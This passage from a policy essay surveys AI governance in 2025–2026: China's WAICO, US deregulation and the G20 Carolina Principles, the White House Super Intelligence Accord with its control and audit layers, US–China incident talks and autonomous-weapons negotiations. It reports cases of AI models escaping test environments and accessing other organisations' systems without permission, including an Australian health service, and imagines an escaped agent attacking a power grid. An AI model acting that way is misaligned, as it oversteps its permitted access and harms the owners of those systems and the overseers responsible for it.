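China has used such a low threshold before. *The Convention on the Establishment of the International Organization for Mediation* (IOMed, 2025) records that this China-backed organisation for settling disputes came into being on 29 August 2025, after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela ratified its convention. That was three months after the signing, less time than China alone took to ratify the AI agreement. A low threshold lets an organisation start quickly, but meeting it doesn't show that many of the signatories will pay for the organisation or use it.

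### A rival institution or a missing one?

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, see WAICO as competitive regime creation, the founding of a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. They argue that China wants to make rules rather than follow other countries' rules, and that it can gain more by opening an organisation to everyone than by competing inside clubs built around Western values. The agreement, signed after they wrote, supports part of their argument because it covers coordination of members' governance rules and technical standards, which an organisation that only delivered aid would not need.

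But poorer countries do get too little help. Guey and colleagues compared fifteen AI institutions and texts, and gave none of the eight Western-led ones their top score for attention to the global divide. The UN and UNESCO received that score, but the UN's proposed global fund still does not exist. A government in Laos or Togo can want training and equipment without opposing the OECD.

China's own offers would fill only a small part of this gap. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, or about eight places a year for each of the more than 130 countries in the Group of 77. He also promised 30 countries a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, and said China would set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and BRICS. These offers are useful, especially the weather warnings, but they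 would not give many countries the computing power to train or run large models. China can deliver all of them without a new organisation, so developing countries' need for help does not fully explain why it founded one.

The members have also not behaved as if they were choosing a side. Georgia signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe's treaty, and Kenya, another signatory, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. The agreement commits the organisation to promoting convergence with the UN's work on AI, and the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference supports the UN's panel and Dialogue. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support fits his long campaign to give every country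 a voice, and it makes the organisation harder to describe as a challenge to the UN.

Morse and Keohane's definition requires rules or practices that conflict with existing ones or significantly change them, and there is no evidence yet that WAICO's do. Its open membership differs from the OECD's approach, but members can still follow the OECD Principles. A clearer conflict would arise if WAICO's members adopted a standard for testing AI models that differed from the safety institutes' methods and required foreign companies to use it. China could also use the organisation to prepare common positions for the UN. Magliveras expects that the UN would find it hard to ignore any rules WAICO produced.

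The mix of tasks suggests that China wanted both to gain influence and to help poorer states, and that many other signatories mainly wanted the help. How the Council divides its budget between training and standards will be better evidence of its purpose than the wording of the agreement.

### The suspicion about Chinese exports

WAICO could also help Chinese companies find customers. China is by far the largest AI supplier among the known signatories, so a platform that matches supply with demand would probably bring more business to Chinese companies than to any others. Companies may donate to the organisation, which can also earn income from joint projects. The World AI Conference, which opened the day after the signing, is a trade fair as well as a diplomatic meeting. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents both the agreement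 and the business deals as results of the conference.

China says it shares its technology instead of keeping other countries dependent on it. China Daily quotes a Chinese official named Zhou as saying that China promotes open-source AI and rejects technological monopolies and "closed and exclusive development models". Xi described China's contributions as "international public goods". The claim has substance because Chinese developers have released many strong models that anyone can download. A government can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if relations with China deteriorate.

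Companies can still make money from a free model, because someone has to supply the computers and install and maintain the system. According to Asia Times, Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued in June 2026 that companies that install factory systems, retrain workers and collect annual fees would earn more than the models' developers. He was explaining China's industrial strategy, but the same business could grow abroad around free Chinese models.

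China's AI exports can also help poorer countries develop. A cheap model that works well in Swahili is useful in Tanzania even if a Chinese company profits from it. Western donors have also tied aid to purchases from their own companies. The greater danger for a poor country is that its engineers learn only one supplier's products and its government cannot afford to switch later. The Council could reduce that danger by opening the platform to suppliers from outside China, including those in countries that have not joined, and by paying for training that covers more than one company's systems.

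## AI as an industry to promote: the United States and the G20

Like China, the United States under the Trump administration wants the rest of the world to use its AI. The administration treats AI mainly as an industry that governments should help to grow. On this view, the most likely mistake is that officials will stifle a useful technology before people have benefited much from it.

When a technology is new, nobody knows which of the feared harms will occur, so lawmakers who act early have to guess. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, since legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared. The harm done by bad rules is also hard to notice. If a law delays a new medicine, the patients who would have taken it rarely know what they missed, so they do not complain. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has made the case against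 early regulation abroad more often than anyone else in the administration. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned out of fear.

Supporters also think most countries already have the regulators they need. A medicines agency knows how to judge a diagnostic tool, and a banking supervisor knows how to recognize unfair lending. Each can adapt its own rules to AI, while a new AI agency would have to learn every sector from the beginning.

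Finally, Kratsios sees more benefit for a country in using AI well in its hospitals, farms and offices than in joining a global authority to govern it. He warned that powers created in the name of safety could become tools of "tyrannical control". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

In Washington, the policy's main advocates in 2025 were Kratsios and two other White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, according to Fortune (2025). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a hands-off approach at the G20 meeting in September 2026. Their companies sell AI or the chips it runs on, so they have an interest in light rules. The industry is divided, however, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models.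 Japan's government is close to the American view. Its 2025 AI law promotes research and use and contains no fines.

The argument about existing regulators works best for AI with a single purpose. If a general-purpose model breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, no medicines agency or banking supervisor is responsible for it. Waiting for evidence is also a better policy for harms that a government can correct afterwards, such as a faulty credit score, than for an epidemic.

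### From Washington to Chapel Hill

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his advisers to write a plan for American dominance in AI.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy at the Paris summit in February, before the plan existed. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's statement.

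The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The Washington Times (2025) described its three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in international diplomacy and security. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, federal agencies were to find and revise or repeal rules that hinder AI, and to examine state AI laws that might also do so.

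The third pillar extended this domestic policy abroad. The plan said that too many efforts in the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20 had favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and it instructed American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation. Trump also signed an order to promote exports to allies and partners of "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, models and applications, according to VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*. That February, Kratsios had told Congress he wanted American AI to become "a default AI of the world".

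In New Delhi a year after Vance's speech, Kratsios said more bluntly, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He cited the UN's Global Dialogue as a forum with an atmosphere of fear. But he spent most of his speech on what the United States would offer other countries. He announced new finance from American development and export agencies for countries that cannot afford AI infrastructure, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers, under the Peace Corps, to help them use it. A National Champions Initiative would integrate foreign companies' products into American systems, and another initiative, led by industry, would develop standards for AI agents.

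The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented all this as help with "sovereign" AI. China's government uses the same word, but for Xi, sovereignty mostly means that each state chooses its own rules. Kratsios agrees but adds that a country becomes sovereign by owning and using the best technology available, even if Americans built it. He said of American companies, "They build it; it's yours."

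Four months later, the United States temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it did not want adversaries to have models capable of powerful cyberattacks. The ban also affected close allies in Europe. A country that owns its data centre can still lose access to the model that runs there if an American company supplies the model over the internet. Models that anyone can download, including the American ones in Kratsios's offer, avoid this problem but are usually weaker than the best closed models.

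### What the G20 ministers adopted

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, which let it choose much of the agenda and propose the first draft of a text. It invited G20 ministers to a two-day meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. On 2 September 2026 they adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*.

The document has 24 non-binding principles in three groups, which cover a technology from research through testing and sale to everyday use. Ministers "aim to" fund basic research, cut the paperwork for grants, buy new technology for public services and train workers. They also favour regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a regulator suspends some of its rules. The principles apply to "emerging technologies" and never mention AI, so a government could equally use them for quantum computing or biotechnology.

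Only a few of the principles deal with how to regulate. Under these, governments should apply existing sector rules to new technologies "where appropriate". Any new regulation should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and should fill gaps without duplicating existing protections. Where existing rules do not fit, regulators should have the flexibility to take a different approach. Governments should also consider, "among other factors", what people lose when a technology arrives late or never.

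Together these principles call for governments to use existing law first and to make new law only for what existing law cannot handle. Each government decides for itself what is novel. A country that wants to license frontier models could argue that a system able to help design a pathogen is novel, while another could cite the same principle to explain why it has no AI law. Ministers also agreed to update rules that technical change has made unsuitable, which could mean tightening or loosening them.

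News reports described the principles as stricter than the adopted text. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a republished Bloomberg article, reported that they call on countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". The adopted text does not discuss new agencies. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary from a database of AI laws, describes a domestic White House proposal that does include the idea. It would promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies" and override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected it in July. The reporters may have relied on American officials' description of the principles, or on an earlier draft. A preference for existing rules weakens the case for a new agency, but a G20 member can create one without contradicting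 what its minister agreed to.

The table compares the American position, from Kratsios's speeches and the domestic framework, with the adopted text.

| Subject | American position | Carolina Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Sector rules | The best way to regulate AI | Apply them "where appropriate" |
| New regulators | None | Not mentioned |
| International governance | "Totally reject" it | Preserve national sovereignty, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions" |
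| Slow adoption | "The critical bottleneck" | One factor among others when weighing rules |
| Foreign technology | American AI as the world's default | Voluntary partnerships that support "domestic technological capabilities" |

The similarities are too close to be a coincidence, and the same officials promoted both. This makes the G20 text a clearer case of national policy becoming international than the Council of Europe's treaty, although the text lost its most distinctive American parts. It also shows that the administration, in rejecting global governance, objects to international bodies that could constrain states but is willing to use an international forum to persuade other governments to regulate less.

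### Why China and the EU could both agree

China gave up very little. The ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", as China's government has long urged. China's own rules cover particular services, so it can describe its system as an example of the approach. The ministers did not mention democracy in the text or ask China to relax its controls on what chatbots may say. The text also fitted a complaint made in China that week, when a social-media account affiliated with state television accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI.

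The principles also did not settle the dispute that matters most to Beijing, which is over American restrictions on chip exports. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said after the meeting that he saw no reason to ease them.

The EU's agreement is more surprising, because the AI Act covers every sector in a single law. Still, the Commission can argue that the Act fills a gap in existing law, for example on general-purpose models. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Act also builds on existing product-safety rules. The qualification "where appropriate" allows for the parts of the Act that these arguments don't cover.

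A longer statement from the same meeting (G20, 2026) does name AI many times, and it uses more of the Europeans' language. In it, ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", "human-centric" innovation and data protection, and acknowledged the AI principles that the G20 had taken from the OECD in 2019. The statement also includes American priorities. Ministers affirmed that consumers will decide through free competition which models suit them best. They also promised to address "unnecessary data localization mandates", which are laws that make companies store data inside a country, though each government can decide which of its own mandates are necessary.

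Refusing would also have had a downside for the EU. The United States was using tariffs and other measures to press it to ease its digital rules, and a quarrel over a non-binding text would have gained it nothing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, welcomed innovation after the meeting but said governments must coordinate against new threats, including recent attacks by rogue AI models.

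The Commission evidently did not think the principles required it to stop enforcing the AI Act. While the ministers met, it was seeking information from more than 30 AI companies under the Act.

Lutnick said all G20 nations had endorsed the framework, and some reports counted "all 20" members. The G20 has 21 members (nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union), but the United States had excluded South Africa from meetings during its G20 presidency, which left 20 if all the others took part. The ministers describe themselves only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", and neither document lists them, so "unanimous" means that nobody present objected. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat in the G20, so no individual African state endorsed the principles.

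G20 leaders will meet at Trump's golf resort in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December 2026, and the United States plans to present the principles there for formal adoption. Adoption would give the text more prestige but would not make it binding. The text may be most useful in arguments about trade, where an American negotiator could object to a G20 member's law by quoting the passage on duplicate rules, which that member had already promised to avoid.

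### A partial turn towards oversight

By the time of the Chapel Hill meeting, the administration had begun to watch the strongest models more closely at home. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test new models before release. An executive order followed on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) repeats that government should not stifle innovators, but adds that more capable AI raises cyber and national security concerns that require coordination with companies.

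The government reviews these models under a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocates of AI policy, supported the aim of safe innovation but asked Trump to publish the framework. While the rules are secret, the public cannot tell what the government looks for or whether it treats companies equally.

A series of actual failures followed. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

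On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an executive order of the same day, in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains. The term here covers all AI, including spam filters, not only systems far more capable than humans.

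The fullest account of the Accord comes from Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
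- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

An audit could show a company that its own safety team had missed a problem, and its directors could not then easily claim ignorance. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Vance defended working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

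The signatories disagree about what the Accord started. Its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang signed the document, which covers biological and chemical risks, although four weeks earlier he had urged governments not to regulate hypothetical harm. He can reasonably reply that he had always wanted companies rather than officials to take charge of safety.

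Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). An intelligence chief is an unusual choice to promote an industry, and the appointment suggests that the White House now sees frontier AI partly as a security problem. The administration is divided over this, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

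The Accord originally had no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
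| Adopt its own minimum standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the December deadline for an auditor by signing a contract, because no date applies to the audit itself. The promise about the board is even weaker, since the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The internal standards could be demanding or trivial, because each company writes its own.

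The Accord resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit more than it resembles the AI Act. Companies again make promises that nobody can enforce, although this time each should also hire an outside auditor. The Accord is also narrower than the Seoul commitments, which included Korean and Chinese companies. Only American companies signed it, and Microsoft and Amazon did not. No other government is a party. Around the time he announced the Accord, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

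Even so, within two years of revoking Biden's reporting rules, the administration was testing models before release and agreeing on a date by which companies should hire safety auditors. It still rejects new regulation, but it no longer treats the risks from frontier models as speculation. If the companies miss their deadlines or another model escapes from a test, supporters of a binding law will already have a list of measures to put into it.

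### A supply-chain pact without a public text

The United States also makes narrower agreements with its partners. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reported on 15 November that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The one-sentence article relays a Financial Times report and does not name the partners or explain what they promised. No government appears to have published the agreement.

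The pact may be an extension of Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI that the United States launched with Japan, South Korea and several other partners in December 2025. Without a text, it is impossible to know whether the nine governments took on new duties, such as common export controls, or only agreed to share information. If the report is accurate, the United States agreed to protect AI supply chains against China ten weeks after both countries endorsed the Carolina Principles in Chapel Hill. The two agreements are compatible, because members promise only voluntary cooperation under the principles and remain free to decide which suppliers to trust.

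## AI as a problem between rival powers: US–China talks and autonomous weapons

In November 2026, US officials were talking to China about keeping an AI accident from becoming a crisis, while the United States was reportedly joining eight partners to protect AI supply chains from China. One reason for such talks is that American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and their governments distrust each other and have large armed forces.

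Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in California and breaks into the control system of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States, but they could not tell whether a general had ordered it or a company had lost control of its software. If a city lost power, China's leaders might retaliate within hours. A Chinese model could cause the same confusion in the United States. The quickest explanation would have to come from the other government, and it would be easier to believe if officials on both sides knew each other and had agreed beforehand what to report.

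People who see AI as a problem between rival powers think the US and Chinese governments should first learn to avoid misunderstanding each other. In their view, this doesn't require shared values or common rules, and wide membership can wait because the two governments can speak more frankly in private than in front of 191 other delegations. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim of the talks was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency arises.

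The argument depends on each government learning of an accident in time and telling the truth about it. A state could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. But without any contact, the other side would probably assume the worst anyway, so these problems are better reasons to design the contact carefully than to do without it.

### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the meeting as a mismatch, with the United States sending technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, and China sending political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation moved from AI risks to politics and trade, and the Biden administration held no second round.

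In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his affirmation conditional on the other's, and neither signed anything. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had its own reasons for the policy. The statement therefore required little of either side, but it gave each country a public standard to hold the other to. It did not cover AI systems that warn of incoming missiles or advise a president on how to respond, although these systems could also help start a nuclear war.

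Talks resumed under Donald Trump, after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found unknown flaws in widely used software. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that they discussed AI only lightly. China announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no date, and the United States issued no matching statement at first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke instead of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

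American analysts disagreed about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander considered both proposals too ambitious. They wanted experts to exchange testing methods and safeguards "in parallel", so that neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They also suggested that the two sides promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

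### One arrangement with two names

The September agreement was close to this last proposal. On the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials as part of the regular trade negotiations and proposed alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that he wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". China's commerce ministry later called this meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), which does not mention the talks in Geneva.

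The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry probably took the lead because they were already meeting often, although defence or intelligence officials might seem a more natural choice for a danger of this kind. The same summit produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the armed forces have a separate track.

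Each government announced the result in its own words. The American column below follows the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese column follows Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and takes the dialogue's name from China's foreign ministry.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
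| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |

The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement does not use the term. The difference is probably harmless for now, because the White House uses the name for all AI and the two descriptions otherwise match. In an emergency, however, an official who took "super intelligence" literally might decide that an accident with an ordinary chatbot did not need reporting.

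The two governments have used vague wording to cover a disagreement before. Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* compares their accounts of the May summit and finds that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity helps leaders announce an agreement, and a general dialogue can survive it, but an alert system has to be more exact.

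### What the incident channel lacks

Some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But neither government has said publicly which incidents count, who will answer, or what should happen next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

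In the example of the power company, the American developer would first have to notice that its agent had escaped and tell the US government. Officials would then decide whether the case was serious enough to report to China. If they reported only cases that caused damage, they might wait until the power went out, but if they reported any unauthorised access, they might send so many alerts that the Chinese side stopped taking them seriously. Bessent's original proposal covered threats to national security, but the American announcement mentions only "SI incidents".

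The alert would also need to reach someone who could act on it. A trade official would have to find an engineer who could check the power company's computers and a general who could delay a response. Contact can fail for political reasons too. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had a telephone link.

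After the call, China would want to know what the agent could do and how to stop it. Answering might reveal a secret weakness in American software or details of a valuable model, but refusing would look suspicious. The channel is supposed to keep either side from mistaking a technical failure for an attack, but in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that this could still happen without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond.

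The most detailed public agenda came from the Chinese side. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social-media account affiliated with state television, proposed that the two countries first agree on risk levels and on what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what to do if a country failed to report. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that there had been too little time in September for such details and that both sides planned to discuss them in November.

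The Trump administration would find it hard to accept a penalty for failing to report incidents. Kratsios responded to the September agreement by insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A shared list of reportable incidents, with no penalty attached, would be a more realistic start.

### The exchange due in November

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting of the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, 北京日报 reported. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been technical-level conversations, "but we don't have anything to announce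 on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That day he also said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control the technology. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

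Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or any decision about the channel by early December. Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, included a picture caption that still described the next round as planned for November with six days of the month left. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

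Bessent made a more specific claim after the Shenzhen talks. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, republished from Reuters). As he described it, human involvement applies to every military decision AI makes, but the limit on autonomy applies only to major actions.

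This understanding goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much less clear. Launching a nuclear weapon is a single decision that everyone would recognise, whereas a "major military action" could be an invasion or one strike on a ship. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each target, or that a person starts an operation in which drones choose hundreds of targets themselves. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

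Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, but the leaders met anyway. This gives some support to MacCarthy and Schonander, who want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, and to McGuire, who thinks even tougher controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. The dispute may still have made both sides less willing to discuss how their models work.

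### Autonomous weapons

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on rules for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995, for example, its members banned lasers designed to blind people, which armies had not yet begun to use widely. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. It is one of the few forums where they can negotiate on military AI, because the UN's new panel and dialogue may discuss only civilian uses.

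Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that a machine may fail to recognise a soldier who is surrendering, and that it may be unclear who is responsible if it kills him. They also fear that these weapons will become cheap enough for armed groups to buy, or will start exchanges of fire faster than commanders can stop them. Many favour banning weapons that nobody could use lawfully or that are designed to attack people, and limiting the rest, such as by restricting where and for how long a weapon may operate.

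Opponents reply that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and that a machine might aim more accurately than a frightened soldier. They also object that inspectors could not easily verify a ban. A drone that needs a pilot's permission to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Verification is a serious problem for a ban on possessing these weapons, but less so for rules on their use, because states already accept many rules of war that nobody can check in advance.

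The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the November meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal by the end of 2026.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the result of 21 November as a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty. Activists said most countries supported work towards a treaty, and accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.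 Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said diplomats are "very slow".

On 20 November, as the Geneva talks neared their end, Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of Trump's trip. The United States was promising that a human would be involved in major actions while refusing a treaty that would let other countries help decide what "involved" means. These positions are consistent only because the Shenzhen understanding is informal.

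Countries that want a ban could negotiate one outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When that convention agreed only to limits on landmines, a group led by Canada concluded a separate treaty banning them in 1997. Countries could also use the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further work on autonomous weapons, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would not bind the militaries most likely to build advanced ones. It might still make such weapons less acceptable and harder to export.

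### Two parties or 128

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel within a week of the American proposal, while the states in Geneva have talked for twelve years without a treaty. The number of parties explains part of this difference in speed, since a single government can block an agreement under the consensus rule.

The difference in task probably matters more. Agreeing to exchange information commits a government to little, and the two sides postponed the hard parts, such as what to report. A weapons treaty would forbid an army to use weapons it may want. The United States and China would struggle to agree on that even if no other countries were involved, and their understanding on "major military actions" is vague for the same reason.

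Talks between two leaders also end more easily. The 2024 dialogue stopped after a single meeting, and the present one depends heavily on Trump and Xi. The weapons talks have survived many changes of government because they are held under an established treaty with regular meetings. They have also let small states and campaigners press the military powers, though those powers can refuse to change their positions.

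### The countries left out

A deal between Washington and Beijing leaves out everyone else who could suffer from an AI accident. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under the September agreement, the United States might tell China about such an incident, but it has made no similar promise to Australia. The two powers might also define a serious incident by what threatens them, and later present that definition to other countries as settled.

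When a reporter asked whether the bilateral talks would be enough, China's foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that China would keep talking to the United States alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration does not want the UN to govern AI at all. A country left out of the talks can therefore expect China to support a wider forum and the United States to resist one.

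Starting with only the United States and China is justified for crisis communication. Other countries would also suffer from a war between the two, so they benefit from a channel that makes one less likely, and they would gain nothing if the two powers waited for 191 others to agree on its design. This argument does not extend to pre-release testing and safeguards, which affect everyone who uses the models, and sharing general methods for these reveals fewer secrets than an alert does. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the talks could gradually grow into a network of specialised officials from more countries, with no power to regulate. The international network of AI safety institutes already does similar work, but China is not a member.

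## Did existential-risk arguments create these institutions?

*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Yet in September 2026 he agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for AI incidents. Rishi Sunak took those fears seriously enough to host a summit in 2023, but its declaration does not mention extinction. An agreement's text is therefore not enough to show why governments made it.

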